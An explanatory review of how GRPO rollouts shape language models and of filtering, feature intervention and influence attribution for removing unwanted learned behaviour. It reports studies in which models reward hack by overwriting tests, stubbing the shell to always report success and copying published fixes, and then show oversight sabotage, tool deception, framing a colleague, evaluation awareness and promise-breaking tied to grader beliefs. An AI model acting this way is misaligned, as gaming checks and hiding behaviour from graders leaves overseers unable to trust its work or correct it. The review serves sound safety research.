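# Removing unwanted information from reinforcement learning training: rollout filtering and feature-level intervention

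## How a rollout changes a language model

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from its own attempts at a task. A developer supplies a prompt, such as a mathematics problem or a bug to fix, and the model writes a complete response, including its reasoning and any actions it takes. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A program or another model scores the response with a number called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over the responses it might write.

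The reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so a model can earn it without doing what the developer intended. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, train a model on arithmetic puzzles where it submits both an answer and the test function the answer has to pass. The model can earn reward by solving the puzzle or by submitting a test that accepts any answer. Earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking, and it is the most studied case of reinforcement learning teaching a model something its developers did not want.

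A developer who notices such a behaviour might look for the rollouts that taught it and leave them out of training (rollout filtering). The developer might instead keep the rollouts and modify the model's internal representations (feature-level intervention), or control which weights are updated. How well these methods can work depends on how a single rollout changes the model.

### One training step

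Most of the work on this question uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as common in training reasoning models. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO replaces that network's prediction with the average reward from several sampled attempts at the same prompt.

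A step begins with a prompt, for which the current policy writes a group of G rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; groups of eight are common in smaller experiments. A reward function scores each rollout, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and A_i is the number of standard deviations by which that reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose eight rollouts receive 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If four pass, the passing ones get an advantage of +1 and the failing ones −1. If only one passes, it gets about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

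A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, excluding the prompt. The gradient of the log-probability, written ∇ log π(τ_i) for rollout τ_i, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the log-probability changes as that weight increases. Moving the weights along the gradient makes the rollout more likely, and moving them against it makes the rollout less likely.

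The update adds these gradients up, each multiplied by its rollout's advantage:

$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta \sum_i A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step (one millionth in *DeepSeekMath*). The sum runs over all the groups in the batch. The full algorithm also divides by the length of each rollout and by the size of the group, clips updates that would change a token's probability too much, and usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The clipping has no effect when the model makes only one update per batch of fresh samples, as it did in *DeepSeekMath*.

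*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) notes that the size of a rollout's contribution is its absolute advantage multiplied by the length of its log-probability gradient. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, the factor corresponding to the advantage is always 1, so training moves the model towards every example. In GRPO the advantage can be negative, and training then moves the model away from the rollout.

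There is some dispute over whether to divide by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls the division a "difficulty bias" that inflates the advantages on prompts which nearly always or almost never succeed, and recommends a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves it out. The effect is milder than that description suggests, because after the division every group with any spread in its rewards has the same root-mean-square advantage. A group where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail therefore doesn't outweigh a more mixed group overall. But the division does give more weight to a rare result within a group. The lone success in the example above gets 2.65 times the weight of a success in the evenly split group, compared with 1.75 times without the division. This matters for reward hacking because the first rollout to find an exploit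 on a prompt where honest attempts fail is a rare success of this kind.

### From the update to a behaviour

To connect the update with behaviour, we need a number B, computed from the weights, that measures the behaviour. For example, B could be the log-probability that the model writes a known exploit on a held-out prompt. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) uses the average gap in log-probability between two animals' names across 40 questions about the model's preferences.

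For a small step, the change in B is roughly the inner product of B's own gradient with the change in the weights. Substituting the GRPO update gives the expression that Kim and Choi use to analyse a training step:

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i\, k_i, \qquad k_i = \nabla_\theta B \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

The learning rate η scales every rollout's effect equally. The advantage A_i depends on the rewards and determines whether the algorithm makes rollout i more or less likely, and how strongly. The factor k_i depends on the model and is the rate at which B rises when the weights move to make rollout i more likely. It is large when the two gradients point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

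A rollout can therefore raise B in two ways. If it scores above its group's average, training makes it more likely, which can raise B, as when an exploit earns a high reward. If it scores below average, training makes it less likely, which can also raise B, as when an honest attempt fails and the model moves away from honest attempts. Someone looking only at successful rollouts would miss the second case.

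Because the advantages within a group sum to zero, only differences in k_i between rollouts of the same group affect B. If making any one of the eight rollouts more likely would raise B by the same amount, the group leaves B unchanged, however high its rewards. The change in B therefore depends on the covariance, within groups, between a rollout's reward and its k_i.

B can also be the log-probability of another rollout, in which case k_i measures how much reinforcing one rollout makes the other more likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses this kind of coupling to derive how GRPO shifts the probabilities of whole trajectories. *Behavior Injection* (2025) derives a related inner product for the influence of a single query, and states that the derivation requires the model to train on fresh samples and the penalty for drifting from the reference model to be small.

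Kim and Choi offer the first-order expression as a diagnostic of the first step, because their optimizer, AdamW, does not follow the raw sum of gradients but rescales each weight's update according to that weight's gradient history. In their runs, on models of one to two billion parameters, a median of only a fifth of the push along the first GRPO direction reached the preference measure. When they recomputed the expression at saved checkpoints, using the distance the weights had actually moved, it gave the right sign for the change in 59 of 60 intervals. Gradients computed at the start of training and held fixed failed to rank the outcomes of individual runs. The expression therefore seems to describe a step well when it happens but to predict poorly over long stretches of training.

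### What a rollout carries

With this in hand, "the information a rollout carries" can have a definite meaning: the difference that including the rollout makes to the model's later behaviour. Train once with the rollout and once without it, and subtract:

$$\text{information about } B = B(\text{trained with it}) - B(\text{trained without it})$$

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define essentially this quantity, with the opposite sign, as a leave-one-out effect. They remove one occurrence of a training sample, replay the rest of the training, including any changes in what the model goes on to sample, and compare the final models. For a single step the difference is approximately η A_i k_i, the rollout's own term in the sum. (Approximately, because removing a rollout before computing the advantages also shifts its group's average.)

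Testing the counterfactual in the definition takes a lot of compute, but it can be done for a whole set of rollouts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to answer "frobnitz" with the nonsense word "QZXBT". A random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". Retraining without the rollouts that received the bonus lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen other rollouts instead did not change the share in any run. The rollouts that received the bonus therefore caused some of the behaviour, but not all of it, because a short supervised warm-up had already taught the model the association. In the first run, about 65% of the test prompts still triggered the behaviour after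 the removal. Results also vary by chance. In the main experiment, three runs with identical settings ended with the behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts, so we could learn little about a rollout's effect by comparing one run with it and one without it.

Unwanted information is most obviously found in the readable text of a rollout. If a rollout contains a rigged test and earns a high reward, the update makes rigged tests more likely, and anyone who reads the rollout can see the rigged test. The definition also covers information that readers can't see.

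The direction of a gradient can carry information that is not visible in the text. The same weights produce many behaviours, so training a model towards one text can also shift an apparently unrelated preference. The size of that shift depends on the model's current weights as well as on the text. The evidence for this comes from supervised fine-tuning. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that contains no readable reference to it, as when a student model picks up a teacher model's fondness for cats from lists of numbers the teacher wrote. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares gradients on number lists from a cat-loving teacher with gradients on ordinary number lists, and finds that the teacher's lists push the student's internal state slightly further in the direction of the teacher's trait. The effect appeared reliably when training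 used a small set of added weights and an adaptive optimizer, but it did not appear when all the weights could change or under plain gradient descent.

The pattern of scores within a group can itself carry information into the model. If two judges score the same eight texts differently, the same texts produce different updates. Kim and Choi isolated this effect in GRPO. Their student model wrote only invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. In 17 of 46 usable experimental conditions, the student's preference moved towards that animal, relative to a student whose judge preferred another. The shifts were small, but in six of those conditions the student wrote only numbers, so a reader would find no mention of an animal in the rollouts.

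### Why the training data keep changing

Supervised fine-tuning uses data that exist before training starts, so deleting one example leaves the others unchanged. Preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, also usually uses a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, however, the policy generates its own training data, so each update changes the probabilities from which the next rollouts are sampled.

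If an exploit appears once in a thousand rollouts, the first batch of about a thousand contains roughly one example. If reinforcing that example doubles the exploit's probability, the next batch contains about two, and training reinforces both. Most of the first example's effect on the final model then comes through later rollouts that would not have existed without it. Removing a hundred examples late in training may therefore achieve less than removing one early, or may achieve nothing if the model soon finds the exploit again.

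Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, point out that this circularity breaks the fixed-dataset assumption behind existing methods for tracing behaviour to training data. They therefore analyse only one round of sampling and updating at a time. Liu and colleagues follow influence across rounds and separate an optimization effect from a sampling effect. In the optimization effect, the rollout changes the weights, and later updates start from there. In the sampling effect, the changed weights produce different rollouts. In a simulated lunar-landing task, Liu and colleagues found that some samples that looked harmful within their own round helped over many rounds.

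Liu and colleagues also found that including the sampling effect made almost no difference to the accuracy of their estimates. On two simulated walking tasks, they compared predicted influence with the measured effect of removing data and retraining. The correlation was 0.192 with the sampling effect and 0.191 without it on one task, and 0.218 either way on the other, so both versions predicted rather weakly. But the comparison covered only two consecutive rounds of PPO, and their theoretical bound assumes a learning rate that shrinks during training. The result is therefore weak evidence about a long language-model run in which an exploit goes from rare to dominant. *DeepSeekMath* gives some reason to expect the sampling effect to matter more as training goes on. Training on correct answers sampled from the current policy did about as well at first as training on correct answers sampled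 from the initial model, and clearly better later, once the two models had drifted apart.

### Monitors, features and adapters

A monitor flags rollouts that contain unwanted behaviour. It may be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, or another language model acting as a judge. A developer can respond by filtering, which removes the flagged rollout's term from the sum, or by applying a reward penalty, which keeps the term but lowers the rollout's advantage.

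Other tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A feature is a pattern in those activations, often a direction, that corresponds to a concept such as deception or the French language. A probe is a small classifier trained on examples with and without a chosen concept to detect that concept in the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labelled examples, to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then have to work out what each feature means. They can use features to flag rollouts on which an unwanted concept is active. They can also intervene more directly by altering the activations during training, which changes k_i because gradients pass backwards through the activations.

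An adapter is a small set of parameters that developers add to a model and train while the model's original weights stay frozen. Ward and colleagues, for example, add neurons to every layer. Whatever the model learns therefore goes into the adapter, which developers can switch off afterwards.

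## What unwanted behaviour rollouts have taught

Researchers have reported three kinds of unwanted behaviour after reinforcement learning. Models learn to exploit the grader, the program or model that assigns the reward. Some models then misbehave in ways unrelated to those exploits. Models also reason more often about whether someone is testing or scoring them. A reader can usually find exploits in the rollout text, but the wider misbehaviour may not appear there, and reasoning about tests can appear in otherwise honest rollouts.

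### Exploits of the grader

Most of the evidence on exploits comes from programming tasks, because automatic tests decide the reward and a model can often find a way around them. In one common exploit, which involves no tampering, an agent that is supposed to repair a software project finds the published fix and copies it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on training its model of that name, describes this as a recurring failure. The agent may find the fix over the network, or in files left behind when someone built the project with the correct patch already applied. When Xiaomi searched its training environments for exploits, it found many that it had not seen during training and that its clean-up procedures did not cover.

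Other researchers build exploitable environments on purpose. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests are wrong. A correct program fails these tests, but the model can pass by ending the program before any test runs, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Training therefore pushes the model both towards an exploit and away from honest attempts, as in the situation described in the previous section.

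Models learn a wider range of tricks when their training environments are more varied. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on many kinds of exploitable programming task. The models learned to overwrite test files, read out the expected answers, and define objects that count as equal to anything. In one environment, Yudelson and Ivanov made the tests hard to overwrite or special-case, expecting the model to need to reason about each problem to evade them. GPT-OSS instead replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. A keyword rule written for the earlier exploits could easily have missed this one.

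Reinforcement learning on programming tasks does not always teach models to cheat, though. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares training on deliberately hackable tasks with standard coding training, using two models already trained to have a particular character. On a benchmark whose tests conflict with the task, the two models cheated 52% and 13% of the time after the hackable training, against 0.5% and 6.4% after the standard training. On a second such benchmark, standard training reduced cheating below its rate before that training. If developers can repair the grader, they may therefore have much less to filter.

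### Exploits that the model never tries

GRPO can only reinforce rollouts that the model has generated. Suppose a training step uses 512 rollouts and the model would attempt some exploit once in 100,000 rollouts. On average the exploit appears once in about 195 steps, and until it first appears, no term in the update rewards it. Updates on other rollouts can still change its probability as a side effect, but a short run may well end before the exploit appears at all.

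This may be part of why EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had so much trouble getting models to reward hack. *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, and included hints from which a model could in principle work out each one. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models on these problems, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs gave the model feedback on a first attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the exploitable grader's scores and a secure grader's scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. That gap overstated the hacking, because many of the rollouts behind it were honest attempts with bugs that the incomplete tests missed.

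Lack of ability seems to be at most part of the explanation. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning to train models on examples of 13 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. When asked in the prompt to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without the request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The researchers suspect that Qwen's reluctance to use exploits unasked also slowed its learning in reinforcement learning, although they did not test this directly.

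Yudelson and Ivanov's models found their first exploits more easily, helped by a curriculum that encouraged exploration. But Kimi never found any exploits in one of the environments.

A developer could try to estimate the chance of an exploit before it becomes common. EleutherAI's *Reward hacking indicators* samples potential exploits by starting the model off with reasoning that makes them more likely, then corrects for how unlikely that reasoning was. Early in training, this method underestimates the true exploit rate by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate offers little reassurance.

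When a filtered run ends without reward hacking, we can credit the filter only if comparable unfiltered runs learned to hack.

### Misconduct beyond the exploit

Training a model on a narrow fault can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley et al. (2025) found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reported that a model can also become misaligned by learning to cheat during reinforcement learning.

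*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes two versions of the experiment at Anthropic, both of which told the model about exploits it might otherwise never try. In one, the prompt described the available hacks but told the model not to use them. In the other, the researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about the hacks, written to look like ordinary articles and blog posts, and then gave no hints in the prompt. In both versions, they then trained the model with reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks and tested it for misconduct in unrelated situations.

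According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the Anthropic study found strong and consistent misalignment in every evaluation, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Preventing the reward hacking, adding varied safety training, and requesting the hack in the training prompt (inoculation prompting) each stopped the misalignment from developing. The documents alone did not raise the misalignment score, which suggests that the reinforcement learning caused it.

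Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models and programming-contest problems. The models consistently learned to hack but did not consistently become misaligned. The overall score is the average rate of misconduct across six evaluations. In the version with hints, the runs they single out as most misaligned scored between 4.0% and 6.4%. In the version with documents, two runs of OLMo 7B scored 12.8% and 10.0%, and two runs of OLMo 32B scored 6.3% and 5.7%. Nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the highest score came from one evaluation, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time.

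Two of their controls weaken the evidence that the rollouts caused the misalignment. OLMo 7B also became more misaligned in a run where the hacks were disabled, so its increase over that baseline is less clearly significant than OLMo 32B's. For two of the four models, including OLMo 32B, training on the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning, contrary to the Anthropic result.

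*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) has a cleaner comparison, with a milder outcome. It compares two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained on the same programming tasks with different graders. By the end of training, the copy with a weak grader that missed changes to the tests hacked about 80% of the time, while the copy with a stricter grader hacked close to 0% of the time. Neither copy gave any misaligned answers on the main evaluation, 44 questions designed to draw out malicious or unethical responses.

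More specific tests did show differences between the two copies. One measured tool deception, where a model confidently answers a question that requires tools it doesn't have. Tool deception became more common during training in the copy that hacked and less common in the other. Another test measured oversight sabotage, where a model removes safety checks to do better on another objective, and this also increased in the copy that hacked. A third test, on whether models invent facts about events after their training data ends, showed no such increase. Because the tasks and the number of training steps were the same, the difference in grading is the natural explanation for the extra deception and sabotage. But there was only one run of each kind, and runs with identical settings can produce quite different results.

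What the grader rewards also seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with graders that rewarded bad advice on health, law or car maintenance, or insecure code, many of the resulting models became misaligned on the main evaluation. The effect was stronger when the starting model had no safety training. A reward is only one number per rollout, far less information than an example answer contains, so the researchers suggest that training may draw on a representation of misalignment already present in the model. (They also find SAE features that control misalignment in fine-tuned models.)

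The main evidence on the other side comes from Yudelson and Ivanov, whose models learned to hack reliably through reinforcement learning alone, with no documents or hints. The models scored about zero for misalignment on the Anthropic study's evaluations, except one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by telling a model during training that reward hacking was evil, but this failed. The same two models did become misaligned through supervised fine-tuning, so they are not simply immune.

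Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models may have learned a collection of separate tricks, or that synthetic documents may encourage a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that goes with a malicious character. They also concede that their training may have been too weak. A reader of their post says that several other attempts to produce misalignment this way failed and were never published. If so, published results would overstate how often it happens.

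These results suggest that learning to hack can make a model more deceptive in related situations, and that broad malice depends on details of the set-up that nobody has yet identified. The wider misconduct is hard to filter out because it may not appear in the training rollouts. A programming-contest problem has no colleague to frame, so a monitor that searched the rollouts for framing would find nothing. In the notation of the previous section, B is the rate of framing, and the rollouts with a positive k_i are ordinary-looking exploits, which a developer would have to remove to prevent the framing.

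### Awareness of being tested or scored

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in use. In earlier work on open models, the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that when a model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, it refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. They also found that these mentions nearly doubled between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that differ only in that OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

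*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracks how often the model mentions being evaluated throughout training, using intermediate checkpoints that OLMo's developers released. At each checkpoint, the model answered 444 harmful or adversarial prompts eight times each, and a judge model checked its reasoning for such mentions. The study also measured how often they occur in the responses used for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, on 6,735 safety prompts that the two stages share.

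| Training stage | Mentions of being evaluated by the model | Mentions in the training responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 1% at the end | Not measured |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Large increase | 21% |
| Preference optimization | Sharp fall | 8% in preferred responses, 1.6% in rejected ones |
| Reinforcement learning | About 1.5 times higher at the end than at the start | Rollouts not released |

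Mentions of being evaluated increased during supervised fine-tuning because the model was imitating responses that often contained them. The fall during preference optimization is harder to explain. The study attributes it to the lower rate of mentions in the preferred responses, but this training favours whatever distinguishes preferred from rejected responses, and the preferred ones mentioned evaluation more often than the rejected ones did. The increase during reinforcement learning is still unexplained because nobody outside the project can inspect the rollouts.

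The authors warned in an earlier draft that they had used different judge models for different stages, which made some comparisons unreliable. They have since said that the published results use one judge throughout and that the warning was out of date. The pretraining figure is still uncertain because models at that stage have not learned to follow instructions, and many of their responses were not in the required format.

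Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety evaluation group, report a similar trend in a larger model. Their paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), examines part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. During this period the model reasoned more and more about how its work might be scored or monitored, in tests of both ability and alignment. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. Successful reward hacking remained very rare, so filtering out the hacks would have removed almost no training data and would probably have left this tendency in place.

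Reasoning about the grader matters more if it changes what the model does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on synthetic documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second copy's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. At an early checkpoint, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

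A monitor that reads only text could miss some of this, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. Anthropic has also used a monitor that looks for such beliefs in a model's activations. It detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

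## Tracing a behaviour to the rollouts that taught it

A developer who discovers that a model has learned to cheat may want to know which rollouts taught it to do so. Attribution means estimating how much each training item contributed to a later behaviour. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, in which the developer retrains the model without one item and compares the results. Doing this for every rollout takes far too much compute. Nautiyal's small experiment, which planted the nonsense word "QZXBT", used about 16,000 rollouts per run, so testing each rollout once would take another 16,000 runs. Researchers therefore estimate a rollout's effect from gradients, and check the estimates by retraining when they have enough compute.

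### What retraining can show

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) defines influence by three choices: the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the training item, and the training process to run afterwards. For example, a developer could delete a rollout or lower its reward, then run either a full retraining or a single update. Different choices can produce different rankings of the same rollouts, even when every calculation is exact. If two methods use the same three choices but give different results, at least one is inaccurate.

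Leave-one-out retraining also understates the influence of items that have near-copies. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, point out that deleting one copy may have no effect even when the copies have a large combined effect. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) similarly objects that removing a training example may barely change the model's prediction on an exact copy of it. Near-copies are normal in reinforcement learning, because a model that has found an exploit that earns reward soon uses it in many rollouts. Each of those rollouts might have a leave-one-out influence near zero, although removing all of them would prevent the behaviour.

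Chance differences between training runs also make attribution harder. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data which look unimportant in one run may matter in the next. It therefore measures an item's influence by how easily one can tell the distribution of outcomes over many runs with the item from the distribution without it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) also finds examples that greatly change the distribution of outcomes without necessarily changing its average.

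Nautiyal's results suggest how many runs such a comparison could take. In the three identical runs described earlier, the rate of the planted behaviour had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If removing one rollout lowered the rate by one percentage point, we would need roughly 7,000 independent runs with the rollout, and as many without it, for the effect to be twice its standard error.

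### Estimating influence from gradients

TracIn, the method that Pruthi and colleagues introduced, follows a single training run and adds up the effects of each item along the way. For a training example z and a test example z′, the score is

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t\in T(z)} \eta_t\; g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$$

Here T(z) is the set of training steps that used z, and η_t is the learning rate at step t. The gradients of the loss (the error that training reduces) on z and z′ at that step are g_t(z) and g_t(z′). Each of those steps moves the weights against the gradient of z's loss, so the loss on z′ also falls if the two gradients point in similar directions. A positive score means that training on z improved the model's performance on z′, and a negative score means that it made performance worse. Keeping the weights from every step is impractical, so researchers compute the inner product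 of the two gradients at a few saved checkpoints.

The loss for a GRPO rollout is roughly minus its advantage times its log-probability. If we replace the fall in test loss with the rise in a behaviour measure B, each term of the score becomes η A_i k_i, the rollout's term in the first-order expression for ΔB.

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on image classifiers. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. They also gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in a training set, then ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two older methods. That result mainly shows TracIn can find outliers, which is easier than finding the cause of a behaviour. TracIn's derivation also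 assumes plain gradient descent without momentum, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains, whereas developers usually train language models with adaptive optimizers.

A long gradient can give an item a high TracIn score even if the gradient points mostly in an irrelevant direction. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) therefore divides each gradient by its length, so that only direction counts. The resulting score, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), is meant to find examples that an attacker has planted in the training data. Such examples can reinforce one another until the model fits all of them easily, which shortens their gradients and lowers their TracIn scores. The same may happen to rollouts that contain an exploit once the exploit is common.

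*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) presents a method meant to work on deep networks, where methods that use little compute often fail, without training the thousands of models that accurate methods require. It trains a smaller number of models on random subsets of the data and computes each example's gradient in each model. It multiplies the gradients by a random matrix, which compresses them while roughly preserving their inner products, and then rescales them so that directions common to many examples count for less. This can be practical with a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning every additional model requires another reinforcement learning run.

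### Why a changing policy makes attribution harder

In supervised training, the model usually sees an example several times, and TracIn adds up the effects. In online reinforcement learning, a rollout contributes to one or a few updates before the developer discards it. Its score therefore leaves out how it changes later rollouts through the sampling effect described earlier. Hu and colleagues warn that the resulting errors may grow exponentially over successive rounds. Extending the gradient calculation to include later rollouts is difficult because sampling is random and has no gradient. A small change in the weights either leaves a sampled token unchanged or replaces it with a different one.

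Retraining without a rollout also becomes harder to interpret. Once the retrained model samples a different response from the original, all of its later training data can differ. The difference between the two runs then reflects chance as well as the effect of the rollout.

The scores also go out of date. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), which concerns training with rewards that a program can verify, measures one prompt's influence on another by the inner product of their policy gradients. Those gradients depend on the current policy, so an accurate estimate requires several fresh rollouts for each prompt every time the policy changes. This is impractical for large-scale training, so the paper proposes an approximation that avoids the repeated sampling.

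### A test with a planted cause

Nautiyal, an independent researcher, built a test suite called BehaviorTrace to find out whether gradient methods work under these conditions. The test needs a behaviour with a known cause, which the planted word provides. In the retraining experiment described earlier, removing the rollouts that had received a bonus for "QZXBT" weakened the behaviour, while removing other rollouts at random did not. The smallest reduction, 15 percentage points, was only three of the 20 test prompts.

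The retraining experiment also differed slightly from the attribution tests, in that the bonus was available throughout training rather than only for the first 200 of 1,000 steps. We therefore have good reason to think that the bonus rollouts were a cause in the attribution tests as well, but no direct confirmation.

In the first attribution test, Nautiyal ranked all the rollouts in a run by their influence on the behaviour and counted how many of the run's N bonus rollouts were in the top N. Choosing at random would find about 9% of them. GAS found 40%, 38% and 42% in the three runs, and TracIn and a simplified version of TRAK did about equally well. But ranking rollouts by the size of their gradients, without reference to the behaviour, found 42%, 40% and 39%.

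This happened because only groups with differing rewards contribute to a GRPO update. The bonus created such differences, so steps with bonus rollouts tended to have larger gradients. All the rollouts in a step also shared a single gradient in this test, so the methods could identify steps that trained the model but not which rollouts in those steps taught it the word. Among early steps with a nonzero update, bonus rollouts made up 43% to 47% of the total, and every method came within about three percentage points of random choice.

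Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs did not contain the text of the original rollouts, so this test used new responses sampled from the step 100 checkpoint. By then, between 82% and 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual. As a result, the average log-probability of a response's tokens, a rough measure of fluency, predicted whether the word was present at least as well as any gradient method did.

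The table gives the results corrected for fluency. Each number is the probability that a method ranks a response with the word above one from the same group without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Run | Gradient direction (GAS) | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| Second | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| Third | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Gradient direction worked in the second and third runs, while gradient size worked in the first and third. No run met the standard Nautiyal had set in advance, which was that direction should clearly beat both chance and size. Sampling new responses from the same checkpoint could also reverse a result. In the second run, it lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. A researcher who had done only one run, or sampled only one set of responses, could have confidently concluded either that direction works or that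 it doesn't.

One signal did appear in all three runs. Nautiyal took the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone and compared it with a target gradient computed from places where the word occurred in real responses. The cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. When the target instead came from an artificial reply that began with the word, the similarities were close to zero or negative. The direction seems to get lost in the gradient of a whole response because the word makes up so little of the text. Scoring passages may therefore work better than scoring rollouts, although a behaviour such as flattery, which can run through an entire response, might leave no comparable signal. (In the planted case a text search would find the word anyway.)

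The retraining evidence supports the claim that a group of rollouts together caused part of the behaviour, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed. A few early rollouts might have caused most of the effect, or each might have been replaceable by the others. No experiment removed a single rollout and retrained, and the gradient scores were too unstable to establish individual contributions. But these results come from one model of 1.5 billion parameters, and GAS was the only estimator that Nautiyal tested on individual rollouts with the fluency correction. Other estimators might do better.

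### Removing data by estimated effect

Attribution could still help with filtering even if it can't identify the cause of a particular behaviour, as long as removing the worst-scoring items improves the model.

Hu and colleagues take this approach with PPO. In each round of training, the policy collects a buffer of records, which in simple environments are single actions along with their circumstances and rewards. They score each record by the inner product of its training gradient with the gradient of a target function:

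$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}(s,a)\right]$$

Here s is a situation, a is the action taken in it, and Â is the estimated advantage of that action. The average is taken over the same buffer, so the method needs no extra data. A positive score means training on the record should make better-than-average actions more likely. The algorithm, iterative influence-based filtering, removes a chosen fraction of the negatively scored records, updates the policy on the rest, and collects a new buffer.

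In a simple navigation game, the records with the worst scores tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates, which rewarded poor moves or penalized good ones. Across six simulated environments, training with the filter matched the intermediate or peak performance of ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while removing records at random made training worse. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the influences of individual records don't simply add up.

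They also trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text. The filter removed about half the data, and training with it matched the result of ordinary training in less than half as many rounds and about a quarter of the total running time.

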